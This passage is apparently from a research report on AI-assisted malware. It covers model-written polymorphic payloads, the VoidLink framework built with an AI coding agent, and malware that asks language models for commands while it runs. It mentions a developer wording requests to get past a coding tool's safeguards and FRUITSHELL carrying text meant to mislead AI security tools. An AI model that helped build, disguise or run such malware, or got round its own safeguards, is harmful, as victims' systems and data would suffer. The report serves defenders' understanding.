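The fixed connections let the test programs call each part and made the parts easier to fit together. In *MalGEN*, 171 of the 943 failed attempts were due to mismatches between separately written parts. But the parts of one payload need to match only one another, not the parts of the other 199 payloads. Hortea and colleagues expect the weakness to disappear if a model writes the whole payload in one piece, but they didn't test this. A single large program would be harder to check and repair in stages,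 so the success rate might fall and the cost might rise.

The model's code may also have recurring features that would make it recognizable even if the model could choose its own connections. In the plain runs, all 100 transfer parts used the same network protocol, data encoding and ten-second time limit. Most of the varied versions differed from this pattern, but two new combinations became common. Defenders might be able to use such patterns to detect the code, although a signature based on a common protocol or encoding would also match many harmless programs.

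The 100% detection rate is a best case for the defender. The researchers chose the signature after seeing all the versions, and they didn't measure how often it would flag harmless software. Unlike the coding tool in the experiment by Roedig and colleagues, the model never saw the signature, so it could not try to avoid it. Still, reusing the same connections is risky for an attacker, because a defender who obtains one copy could write a rule that catches the rest.

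### What the experiment left out

The experiment starts with an attacker who can already run programs on the victim's computer. Hortea and colleagues did not model how the attacker gets in, how the payload reaches the machine or how it gains higher permissions. None of the four parts restarts the payload after a reboot. Of the six levels of success, the payloads reached function. The researchers barely tested portability, because the script ran on a machine with Lua and a networking library already installed, and it sent the files to a server on the same machine.

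They also excluded behavioural detection, probably the most important omission for judging polymorphism. Every version has to read a set of files, encrypt them and send them away, however different its code is. Behavioural tools may therefore work as well here as they did against the rewritten scripts in the experiment by Roedig and colleagues.

In *MalGEN*, about 46% of the model-written programs were not flagged by any VirusTotal engine. The researchers also trained seven standard machine-learning detectors on records of what ordinary malware and harmless programs did when they ran. The detectors were right about 85% to 94% of the ordinary test programs but only 65% to 78% of the model-written ones. They could therefore still identify most of the model-written programs by their behaviour. These were textbook detectors with small training sets, so a commercial product could do better or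 worse.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (June 2026) compares behaviour more directly, by running each model-written program and the real malware it imitates in separate virtual machines that start from the same state. A simulated network answers the programs' requests so that they reveal as much of their behaviour as possible. Comparing the text alone would miss code that looks strange but still does its job.

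### Models small enough to travel inside malware

The Madrid and Naples system runs on the attacker's side and uses a commercial model over the internet. Malware could also get code from a remote model while running on the victim's machine, but defenders could watch the connection and the provider could close the account. Malware that carried its own model would avoid both problems and could work on a network cut off from the internet.

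Size is the main obstacle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 750 megabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter. Even the compressed file is very large to copy onto a computer unnoticed, and running the model uses a lot of memory and processing power, which monitoring software could notice. Much larger open-weight models write better code, but few victims have the hardware to run them. An attacker would therefore want the smallest model that could do the job.

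Hortea and colleagues gave the file-search task to seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The five smallest never succeeded, and the model with half a billion parameters succeeded 0.5% of the time. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, wrote working code in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. If attempts are independent, it would need about 20 attempts on average to produce this one part. The small models did not attempt the other three parts.

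The largest of the small models produced more varied code than Opus 4.6 by both measures, with average distances of 0.45 for structure and 0.42 for meaning. The researchers attribute this to errors such as stray text and unfinished blocks of code. That is hard to reconcile with the 126 programs having passed the tests, because Lua won't run a file with an unfinished block. Whether or not the researchers are right, a high distance score is not evidence that a model codes well.

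The same four researchers tested these seven models again in October, in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*. They asked for two programs, one that lists the files on a computer and a backdoor, each in Python and in Lua. Models learn from far more Python than Lua, so comparing the two shows how well their skill carries over to a less familiar language. They also varied how much help the request gave. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B produced at least one working program in five attempts.

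| Task | Plain request | Steps spelled out | Steps spelled out, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files, Python | 72% | 99.8% | 100% |
| List files, Lua | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 5% | 43% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 90% | 99% |

The model succeeded at listing files in Lua on a single attempt 6% of the time with a plain request, close to the 5.1% in the May experiment. With the steps spelled out, it succeeded 36% of the time.

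Whoever spelled out the steps for the model had already designed the program, so the near-perfect scores do not show that the model could work alone. Malware that carried such instructions could just as well carry the finished code, which would be far smaller than the model. The main advantage of including the model would be that it could write the code differently on each machine. But the instructions would be a fixed text inside the malware, and a signature might match them.

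Detailed steps also did not help the smaller models. With them, the half-billion-parameter model's success rate within five attempts on the Python file-listing task fell from 81% to 20%. No model under 300 million parameters succeeded at either task with a plain request. Restrictions hurt the larger models too. When the request ruled out certain software libraries, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's success rate on the file-listing task fell from 72% to 0%. Malware may well face such restrictions on an unfamiliar computer, where the libraries it needs may not be installed.

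*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* checked first whether the models' code was valid, then whether it contained the required functions and libraries, and finally whether it worked when run. The smaller models mostly failed one of the first two checks, while the largest model's failures more often came at the third.

This difference affects how much a repair loop can help. The researchers sent error messages back to the models for up to ten rounds. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B improved steadily in Python and less in Lua, while the smaller models barely improved.

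The October experiment did not test extra training on malware tasks, which might let a smaller model succeed, or compression, which would make a model easier to carry but might make its code worse. The models ran on a server with a powerful graphics card, so the results don't show how quickly or quietly they would run on a victim's ordinary computer.

Malware may not need to bring a model if the computer already has one. Google's Chrome browser now downloads a small model, Gemini Nano, to many desktop computers for tasks such as summarising text. In November, Fleshman and Lucas tested whether an intruder could use it to find and collect secrets (*Living off the Local Model*, 2026). In their simulation, the model had to read a password from a photograph, open an encrypted archive and pick out the file containing a private key. It only chose among six tools that the researchers had prepared,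 and wrote no code.

The model completed the operation in 60% of trials when given a general goal, and in 41 of 50 (82%) when given a numbered plan and a checklist of finished steps. In two of the nine failures, it found the key but copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it ran out of steps after misreading the password. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model can reliably carry out somebody else's plan but not make its own.

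A larger local model did much worse when it had to work out its own commands. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) connected a model with eight billion parameters to standard hacking tools and had it attack a practice machine that is vulnerable by design. A controlling program ranked the possible targets and blocked some kinds of faulty command. The model gained full control through some of the machine's services without help from a person or a cloud service, but it completed only 10.9% of its tasks, where a task counted only if the model gained verified control. It invented commands, misread results and repeated actions that had already failed. The model ran on the attacker's side with no malware built around it, so the experiment did not test whether a victim's computer could run such a model unnoticed.

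## VoidLink: one developer, an AI coding tool and 88,000 lines in a week

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. It does much more than the payloads in the Madrid and Naples experiment, which had four short parts and did one job, and it has turned up on real companies' computers. Check Point found the first samples in December 2025. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, treated them as the work of several developers with a "high level of technical expertise". A week later, the company reported that an AI coding tool had written almost all of the code, probably under one person's direction.

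### The first assessment

VoidLink's main part is an implant, a program that stays hidden on a victim's machine and runs commands sent from the attacker's server. It recognises five large cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and collects passwords and keys that open other systems. Its rootkits hide it from lists of running programs by altering what the operating system reports. The attacker controls the implant from a web dashboard, which offered 37 plug-ins when the analysts examined it. Most laboratory malware serves one or two of the attacker goals in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, but VoidLink has parts for nearly everything that follows the initial break-in, including keeping access, stealing credentials, moving to other machines and avoiding detection.

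The samples were evidently unfinished. Many still contained debugging information, one method of linking infected machines was incomplete, and one plug-in couldn't work because it was compiled for a Mac. Check Point Research had seen no infections at that point.

The analysts wrote this first report before they knew about the AI tool, so excitement about AI can't have inflated their opinion that VoidLink was "far more advanced than typical Linux malware". They also guessed that it was a commercial product because its documentation was thorough, but the thoroughness turned out to come from a language model.

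### What the leaked files prove

The developer had left a folder on a server open to anyone. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, describes its contents: source code, test results, planning documents in Chinese, and files from TRAE, a coding environment with a built-in AI agent, made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

TRAE automatically saves parts of a user's instructions to files, which are the most direct evidence of AI authorship. The developer gave the agent design notes for a command-and-control system, apparently along with some existing code, and asked for an architecture and a plan. Some of the wording was probably meant to get past the tool's safeguards, which evidently did not stop the project. The files preserve only part of the conversation, so they don't show how much of the final code the model wrote.

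The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. It sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams, each using a different programming language, and the full set of plans runs to 30 weeks or more. Check Point Research concluded that a model had made up the teams, although the plans, taken literally, describe a well-funded organisation. The documents had the uniform formatting and exhaustive detail typical of model output, and the analysts had watched VoidLink grow much faster than the schedule allowed.

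That speed is good evidence that a model did most of the coding, but it doesn't show how many people were directing the model. The claim that there was only one developer is probably the least certain part of the account. In its January report, the company said only that a single person was "likely" in charge, and it dropped the "likely" in later reports.

The folder also contained detailed rules for how the code should look, and the source code followed them so closely that the analysts had little doubt the model had worked from those rules. The match is strong but not conclusive evidence, because it would look the same if the tool had derived some of the rules from existing code.

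The size and end date come from a test record of 4 December, which describes VoidLink as functional and more than 88,000 lines long. Someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then, so the end date doesn't depend on the developer's own files. The start date does depend on them, and it marks when planning was under way, which may not be when the first code appeared.

Writing 88,000 lines in seven days means about 12,600 lines a day, or 21 lines a minute over a ten-hour day. Nobody types working code that fast, so most of it must have come from a model or from earlier code. The developer could hardly have read it all carefully either.

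The files are evidence of a very large speed-up, but its size can't be calculated from them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) concludes that AI compressed into one week what would normally have been a 30-week effort by three teams. But the 30 weeks come from the plan, which a model wrote, so they are a model's estimate of how long people would need. The test record also doesn't show that the agent had finished everything in the plan by 4 December, and some features were still incomplete in January.

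### How a plan, short cycles and tests make a large program possible

The approach is called spec-driven development. The developer describes what the program should do, and the model turns the description into a design, written standards and a list of tasks. After that, an agent writes the code in sprints, short cycles that each have a list of features to add and tests to pass. Each sprint ends with working code, which the developer saves as a restore point in case the model breaks something later.

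Written standards help prevent mismatches between separately written parts, which caused some of *MalGEN*'s failures. VoidLink's documents specified the message formats and the connections between parts in advance, so an agent could write one plug-in from the shared rules and its own task, mostly ignoring the rest of the 88,000 lines.

Restore points matter more as a project grows. Suppose a project has n sprints and each attempt at a sprint succeeds with probability p. If the developer can return to the last good version after a failure, the project takes n/p attempts on average. If every failure meant starting the project again, it would take (p^−n − 1)/(1 − p). With an 80% success rate, a ten-sprint project takes 12.5 attempts with restore points and about 42 without them. A twenty-sprint project takes 25 with them and about 430 without. Real programmers would try to repair a broken program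 before starting again, so the true difference is smaller, but errors do become much harder to fix as they accumulate.

The method depends on the tests, because later sprints build on any fault the tests miss. According to Check Point Research, the developer still did the testing and integration and refined the specifications, acting like a manager deciding what a team should build next. The developer also supplied the original idea.

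Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyses a second leak, the source code of the rootkits, which the company attributes to the same source because the servers and the language of the comments matched. The rootkit had gone through at least four generations. The leak included ten successive versions of one function, which hides network connections from a common Linux tool, and the developer had dropped an earlier approach after it made the operating system unstable. It also included copies compiled for particular versions of Linux, so somebody had tried the code on real systems.

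Elastic Security Labs concludes that a person set the requirements and tested the results on real machines, while the model wrote the code and revised it in response to errors. This process looks less orderly than an agent working through a list of sprints. A rootkit's behaviour depends on the exact version of the operating system, so a model can't get it right by testing in a single sandbox. The developer's access to suitable machines was therefore important, even if the model wrote every line.

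### Check Point's replication

Check Point Research checked the account by loading the leaked documents into the standard version of TRAE and telling it to build the framework sprint by sprint. The model gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The result makes the claim of AI authorship more credible and shows that a commercial tool could turn the documents into code without the original developer.

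It is weaker evidence about speed and quality. The company published no timings or line counts for its copy, and didn't report whether the copy worked as malware. Some resemblance was likely, because the documents specified the structure, features and style of the code.

The replication also skipped the design step, where a developer's knowledge should matter most, because the leaked documents already contained the design. A better test would give experienced malware developers and beginners the same tool and the same goal, without the documents, and compare their results. Nobody has published such a test for a framework of this size.

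### An earlier version and its victims

In February, researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reported in *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) that attackers had been using VoidLink since September 2025. The attacks continued into January 2026, mostly against technology companies, but also against some in finance. The group behind them, which has probably existed since at least 2019, broke in using passwords it already had or flaws in server software. It did not seem to use AI tools during the break-ins.

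VoidLink went well beyond the laboratory programs described so far, because it ran on machines its developer did not control. Cisco Talos did not report how many victims there were or what the attackers took. It also couldn't rule out that the activity was part of red-team exercises, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to test them. VoidLink logs every action and has a separate account type for observers, which would suit work under legal or corporate supervision.

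The September victims also cast doubt on the claim that VoidLink was built in a week, because the planning documents date from late November. Cisco Talos thinks that the early victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, the agent spent that week rebuilding a program that already worked well enough for someone to use in break-ins, rather than creating one from scratch.

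Check Point Research had noticed signs of a starting codebase, but described it as minimal and thought the model had completely rewritten it. Nobody has established whether this code was version 1.0, how long it was, or whether a model had written it too. Even a complete rewrite is easier than a first version, because many design decisions are already made and the developer can compare the new code with a working program. The reports support the narrower claim that someone with an AI coding tool produced a large, working version of the framework in about a week.

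### How good the code is

Line counts measure only the amount of code, and models tend to write a lot of it. The figure of 88,000 may include tests, copied libraries or automatically generated files. The rootkit leak, for example, contained three copies of one such file. The hardest parts can also be short. The three stand-alone rootkit modules that Elastic Security Labs examined each have between 767 and 1,148 lines, about 1% of the framework's reported length.

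VoidLink's design is a better guide to its quality. A rootkit of this kind normally works only on the version of Linux it was compiled for. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, found that VoidLink's server could address this limit by compiling a suitable rootkit for each victim on request, which Sysdig had not seen in any earlier malware.

The details are less polished. Sysdig noticed that two channels for controlling the rootkit number the same two commands in opposite order, probably because the channels were developed separately. Downing's *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, reports that the implant numbers its start-up stages up to eight but skips seven and uses five twice. This is consistent with a model writing the stages in separate sessions and nobody checking the sequence. The implant also logs its actions in long, clear messages,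 which experienced malware developers usually remove.

None of these faults stopped the program from working. Downing calls VoidLink deployable and not a proof of concept, while Cisco Talos calls it a "near-production-ready proof of concept". They differ mostly in wording, since both describe a capable tool. Attackers have already used VoidLink on victims' machines, so it is more than a proof of concept.

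There is less evidence on how well VoidLink evades security software. It looks for security products on each machine and changes its behaviour to be harder to detect when it finds one, but none of the reports measures how often this works. Sysdig says that its existing rules for suspicious behaviour detect VoidLink as it installs itself. Sysdig sells the product that uses those rules, but its claim is plausible because behavioural detection also worked well against the rewritten scripts in the experiment by Roedig and colleagues.

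### Whether AI authorship is visible

Check Point Research argued in March that AI's role in VoidLink had been invisible until the leak, and that analysts should now assume AI involvement in malware by default. Check Point's own mistake in January supports this argument. But Sysdig had suspected AI on 16 January, four days before the leak became public. It put the probability of AI assistance at 70% to 80%, based on the malware itself. Its evidence included debugging messages in a perfectly consistent format, the same version number on every component, and the placeholder name "John Doe", which is common in model output.

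The percentage was a judgement with no known error rate, and careful human programmers also write consistent messages. The suspicion was still right, but the program did not show how much the model had done. Sysdig thought a skilled developer had most likely designed VoidLink and used AI for routine parts, while the leaked files suggest that a model wrote nearly everything.

Analysts' expectations also affect what they see. The implant that Downing examined after the leak was one of the files listed in Check Point's first report. The first analysts saw the work of experts in it, while Downing saw model output with "little oversight". Downing also took the leftover messages as a sign of carelessness in a finished product, but the file may have been an unfinished build. A release version might have had far fewer traces of AI use, and a developer who wanted to hide them could remove most of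 them.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, makes the more moderate claim that AI involvement is "often invisible in the finished artifact", which fits the evidence better. Counting files that look AI-written therefore can't show how common AI-built malware is, because the count would mostly include unfinished versions and the work of careless developers. Assuming AI involvement by default doesn't solve the problem, since it doesn't separate AI-built files from the rest.

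### Helping experts or equipping beginners

The reports disagree about how much skill VoidLink required.

| Source | Main material | View of the human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | Leaked plans and source code | Deep security knowledge combined with a disciplined method |
| Sysdig | Malware samples | A skilled developer supplied the expertise and the architecture |
| Elastic Security Labs | Leaked rootkit source code | Moderate knowledge of Linux is enough, with repeated testing |
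| Downing | One implant | Little review of the code, and a lower skill barrier |

If AI mainly amplifies experts, about as many people as before can build something like VoidLink, but each of them can do the work of a team. If it equips beginners, many more people can build it. Check Point Research supports the first view by contrasting VoidLink with what it sees on criminal forums, where people mostly ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine, and get unimpressive results. But skilled developers have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum. Method is also not the same as expertise, since a beginner could learn to write a specification and ask for tests without knowing much about Linux.

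Some of the evidence for the developer's expertise is also ambiguous. Sysdig took the precise Chinese comments in the rootkit's code as a sign of real knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Elastic Security Labs took the comments in closely related code as a sign of AI, because they covered basics that an experienced kernel programmer would never bother to explain. A model can write precise technical comments in Chinese, so the comments are weak evidence of the developer's own knowledge. The architecture and the choice of programming languages are weak evidence too, because the model produced most of the plan that specified them.

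The developer wrote the first design notes, tested rootkits on several versions of Linux, recognised when they failed and fitted them into a working attack. This is better evidence of the developer's skill, because a model could not easily have done it. It suggests experience with Linux and hacking, though perhaps not the years of kernel programming that such a rootkit once required. Leaving the whole project in an open folder was a beginner's mistake, but it has little to do with the ability to build malware.

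VoidLink probably shows AI helping an already capable developer do more, and it is not evidence that a complete beginner could do the same. The agent in Sperisen and colleagues' experiment needed only simple instructions to solve hacking challenges, but each challenge had a definite solution. Someone building a framework has to decide what it should do and judge whether the result is good. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* expects the gap between disciplined and casual users to close because the methods are public. Better models could also close it by asking for missing details and running more of the tests themselves.

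### Whether VoidLink began an era

The January report's full title describes VoidLink as evidence that an era of advanced AI-generated malware has begun. Check Point Research argued that earlier AI-written malware had come mainly from inexperienced criminals, such as the ransomware group FunkSec, or had largely copied open-source tools. VoidLink is good evidence that AI-written malware can now be much better than that, because the analysts thought highly of it before they knew AI was involved. This is true even if the model had an earlier version to build on.

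One example is not enough to support the claim of a new era. The public summary of Check Point Research's July report said that AI now builds "deployment-ready malware and attack suites", but the only framework it named was VoidLink. Investigators have found AI-written code in other attacks during 2026, but that alone doesn't make those programs comparable to VoidLink. The lack of a second well-documented case is weak evidence against the claim, since VoidLink came to light only because its developer left a folder open.

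The claim is more convincing as a forecast. The developer used a commercial product and a method that ordinary software companies had adopted during 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. The developer's knowledge of what to build and how to test it was scarcer. If that skill mattered as much as the March digest suggests, frameworks like VoidLink should come mainly from existing malware developers working much faster. If moderate knowledge is enough, as *Illuminating VoidLink* suggests, they should also start to come from people who could not have written one before.

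## Malware that asks a language model for code while it runs

With VoidLink, the model finished its work before the malware reached a victim. A smaller group of programs sends requests to a model from the infected computer, then runs the code the model returns or carries out the action it picks. Netskope was studying this design when it tested unchecked scripts. Since mid-2025, investigators have found several examples, including a Russian espionage tool and a university prototype that a security company mistook for real ransomware.

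### How the design works and what it costs

The malware usually contains a written request, the internet address of an AI service and an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account to charge. Leaving the malicious code out of the file helps the malware avoid detection by static signatures. The request can include details of the machine so that the answer suits it. A model can also make decisions that an operator would normally make. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco Talos, calls this "effort displacement", meaning that a whole phase of the attack moves from the operator to the software, which continues while the operator is away.

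Malware of this kind depends on a service the attacker doesn't control. If the provider cancels the API key, every copy that uses it loses access to the model. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, interviewed in O’Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025), thought this made the approach weak for future malware. He added that a call to Google's Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. The same call would be much less noticeable at a company whose staff use Gemini all day.

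Removing the payload from the file hides some patterns that defenders could search for, but the malware still has to carry its request, address and key, which they can search for instead. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a free toolkit that searches for these traces with up to 24 filters. It uses only information about each file, such as text extracted from it and its behaviour in a sandbox, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware. Harmless AI applications contain many of the same traces, so CAIRN then looks for combinations that suggest malicious use.

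The most basic problem is that nobody tests the code before it runs. Suppose a program replaces itself with a new version every hour, each new version works with probability p, and a broken version can't request a replacement. The chance that it still works after n hours is p^n. With a 95% success rate, about what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved per call in the Madrid and Naples experiment, the chance is 29% after one day. With a 99% success rate, it is 79% after one day and 18% after a week. Ordinary malware doesn't have this problem, because its developer can test the code once and send the same working copy to everyone.

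### The programs in Google's November 2025 report

On 5 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Attackers had previously used AI mainly to work faster, it argued, and were now using AI-enabled malware in live attacks. It listed five programs, four of which send requests to a model. The fifth, FRUITSHELL, instead contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools.

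PROMPTFLUX, which got the most attention, is a Windows script that opens a decoy installer and tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders. One component periodically prompts Gemini for code that antivirus software would miss, and another version prompts it to rewrite the whole program every hour. But the malware's author had switched off the function that would have used the new code and left other features unfinished. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device or a network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

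Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google analysts found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The malware was meant to be hard to detect, but it couldn't work without contacting Gemini, so this search could find it. Its developer had been uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see which antivirus products recognised them.

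The evidence that attackers used PROMPTSTEAL is much better. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the team found it on 10 July 2025 in a phishing campaign against Ukrainian government authorities. The attackers used a hijacked email account and disguised the malware as a document from a ministry. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government. Google made the same attribution without qualification, and MITRE now lists the malware among APT28's tools.

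PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image-generation program. In the background, it asks Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted on the Hugging Face platform, for one-line Windows commands. It runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server. The attackers probably used stolen keys to access the model.

This was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen malware query a model in a live operation. It didn't report how often the commands worked or what the attackers obtained. The model probably contributed little, because the malware sent fixed requests for ordinary commands to describe the computer and copy documents into one folder. A programmer could have written those commands once and stored them in the file. By having the model generate them, the attackers gained some variety but risked getting a wrong command.

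QUIETVAULT, which Google also saw in real operations, steals the access tokens that programmers use for GitHub and NPM, two services for sharing code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. The attacker therefore doesn't need their own key, but the search works only on machines that have such tools, mostly those of software developers.

The fourth program, PromptLock, came from university researchers rather than an attacker. The security company ESET (2025) found it on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that it was an NYU research prototype. In a correction dated 3 September 2025, ESET wrote slightly more cautiously that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples, which supports the view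 that PromptLock was a proof of concept.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype. The program contains only instructions in plain English, and a model writes the malicious code on the target machine. The system examines the machine, creates a payload and writes a personalised extortion message without human help. Open-weight models produced working ransomware components and kept the whole cycle running in several environments. The PromptLock samples could run on Windows and Linux and had the model write scripts in Lua, which the Madrid and Naples system also used. ESET found signs of a function for destroying data, but it did not appear to be implemented.

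Of the five programs on Google's list, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT used a model while running and had appeared in real attacks.

### The argument over whether the samples mattered

Security researchers outside Google soon objected, mostly to PROMPTFLUX. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Marcus Hutchins calling it "AI slop malware". Hutchins wrote that the malware's author wrongly assumed Gemini knows how to evade antivirus software. He added that nothing ensured a new version would differ from the last one or work, and that the function for generating new versions was switched off.

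Hutchins was clearly right about the lack of testing. One version's request told Gemini to keep the parts the next version would need, but nothing checked that it had. His point about antivirus software also has some support, since having a model disguise malware mostly backfired for Pa Pa and colleagues and typically helped only modestly in *LLMalMorph*.

The objection about variety is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote quite different versions of the same program in Madrid and Naples without being asked. But PROMPTFLUX had a smaller, older type of model rewrite existing code, which may produce less variety than writing from scratch.

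In O'Flaherty's article, Tony Gee of the consultancy 3B Data Security called the discoveries "pretty minor". Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 expected PromptLock and QUIETVAULT to have little or no effect on defenders, because more than a third of the scanners on VirusTotal detected the first and more than half detected the second. Those figures date from late November 2025, when PromptLock had been public for almost three months, so they don't show how many scanners would have caught the samples on the first day.

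Rik Ferguson of Forescout took the findings more seriously, because they were the first evidence of AI working inside an attack. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, agreed that most of the malware was experimental, but he called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical soon.

Google and its critics disagreed less about the facts than the headlines suggested. Google had already described PROMPTFLUX as experimental and harmless in its current form. It based its claim of a new phase on malware that attackers had deployed, and the critics said little about one such program, PROMPTSTEAL. But deployment doesn't show that the model helped. APT28 could have stolen the same documents with fixed commands, and Google published nothing to suggest that the model made the theft easier to carry out or harder to detect. Attackers had used the technique in an operation,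 so the phrase "new operational phase" was accurate in that sense, but it was premature if it meant that the technique worked better than older ones.

In Scholes's *AI malware* (2026), Hutchins returns to this comparison, pointing out that criminals could already buy tools that rewrite malware automatically and that these tools work well. He sees no reason for them to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". The security industry also responded to such tools long ago by adding behavioural detection. Hutchins works for Expel, which sells threat detection, but the experiment by Roedig and colleagues supports the point. The argument is strong against using a model only to vary code, but weaker when the model adapts to the victim's machine, which a rewriting tool can't do.

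### HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was more restrained and said that experimental AI techniques had not caused "revolutionary paradigm shifts" in the threat landscape. It also described HONESTCUE, malware that Google first observed in September 2025, before the argument over PROMPTFLUX began.

HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for the source code of a small program that only downloads and starts another piece of malware. It compiles the code and runs it in memory, so this stage leaves no file on the disk. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, it was built to use what the model returned. Many harmless programs also need the requested function, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thought a model provider would be unlikely to recognise the request as malicious without more context. Safeguards that assess one request at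 a time are therefore not much use against HONESTCUE.

In HONESTCUE, too, the model contributes little. The request specifies exactly what the code should do, and the malware that does the damage is an ordinary file stored on a server. HONESTCUE still depends on Gemini, and it runs the code Gemini returns without checking whether it is correct. All the samples came from a single VirusTotal account and changed only slightly from one to the next, so Google judged that one person or a small group was testing a proof of concept.

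A model is more useful in PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET discovered. ESET reported that the malware used Gemini to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) showed that the component that uses Gemini was more general. It sends Gemini a goal and a text description of everything on the screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, and the malware imitates a tap or swipe there. The goal isn't fixed in the main request, so the same component could probably carry out many tasks.

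Android menus differ between manufacturers and versions, so older malware that taps a fixed list of screen positions can work on one phone and fail on the next. A model that reads the current layout doesn't need such a list. The description of the next screen can also show whether the last tap worked.

PROMPTSPY can also keep working after a key is revoked, because its operators can send it new Gemini keys and a new server address without reinstalling it. This requires a working command-and-control connection, so the model adds to the attacker's usual infrastructure rather than replacing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the assets it had linked to PROMPTSPY, found no infected apps in Google's app store, and reported no confirmed victims.

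CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, goes furthest in handing decisions to models. Cisco Talos disclosed it on 22 September 2026. Once installed, it queries up to four models in turn, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google. Each votes on what to do next, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. It has no channel for a person to give it orders, and Fetterman believes it is the first publicly documented Windows malware to run itself this way.

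The models choose from a limited set of actions instead of writing code, which removes most of the risk of broken output. It also removes most of the variety. The program's functions are already in the file, so ordinary signatures can detect it. The local model that Fleshman and Lucas tested worked in a similar way.

TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that the program can keep running if one provider is unavailable. Having the models vote might also reduce mistakes. If there are two possible actions and each model independently picks the better one 80% of the time, a majority of three models is right about 90% of the time. A fourth model doesn't improve on that if ties are settled at random, so it is more useful as a spare. The gain from voting is likely to be smaller in practice, because models trained on similar text tend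 to make similar mistakes.

Nobody outside the developer's circle is known to have seen CLOSEDQUORUM work. Fetterman read the code but did not run a full attack, because the public copy had placeholders instead of keys. Development versions show that the keys are inserted when the program is built, so anyone who obtained a working copy could probably extract them all and report them to the providers. Traces in the file connect the developer to posts about credit card fraud on criminal forums since 2025, but Cisco Talos has not confirmed any use against a victim.

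| Program | What the model supplies | What investigators established | Use in real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware | Requests to Gemini; self-rewriting switched off | None; could not compromise a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands | Runs the commands and sends out the results | Yes, by APT28 in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for secrets, using the victim's own AI tools | Steals tokens and other secrets | Yes |
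| PromptLock | Lua scripts for ransomware | Worked in university tests | None; research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches other malware | Compiles and runs the model's code | None reported; proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on a phone | Steers the phone's interface; keys can be replaced | None confirmed |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Votes on the next action | Decision process read from the code; no full run | None confirmed |

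PROMPTSPY is the strongest counterexample to the criticisms made in 2025. Its use of a model is enabled, solves a problem that fixed code handles badly, and continues to work if a key is lost. CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to avoid depending on one provider, but this has not yet been demonstrated in practice. The criticism that the code was never used does not apply to HONESTCUE, but the other criticisms do. None of the three has been shown to work better against a real victim than malware without a model.

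Attackers don't seem to have adopted the design quickly either. Fetterman told reporters that PROMPTSTEAL had led him to expect a boom in AI-enabled malware. About a year later, according to TechSpot, he could find only about nine named families, some of them research prototypes. CAIRN has since found around 20 more samples. That is still a small number, although the toolkit can only find uploaded malware that leaves the traces it looks for.

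### A research worm that runs its own model

Researchers in Canada and Britain built a worm that uses an open-weight model running on the computers it has infected instead of a commercial AI service, so no provider can cancel its key or refuse its requests. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the worm breaks into a machine, copies itself there and attacks the next one. It works out an attack for each machine it meets. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry, carried a fixed set of exploits, so owners could stop them by fixing those particular flaws.

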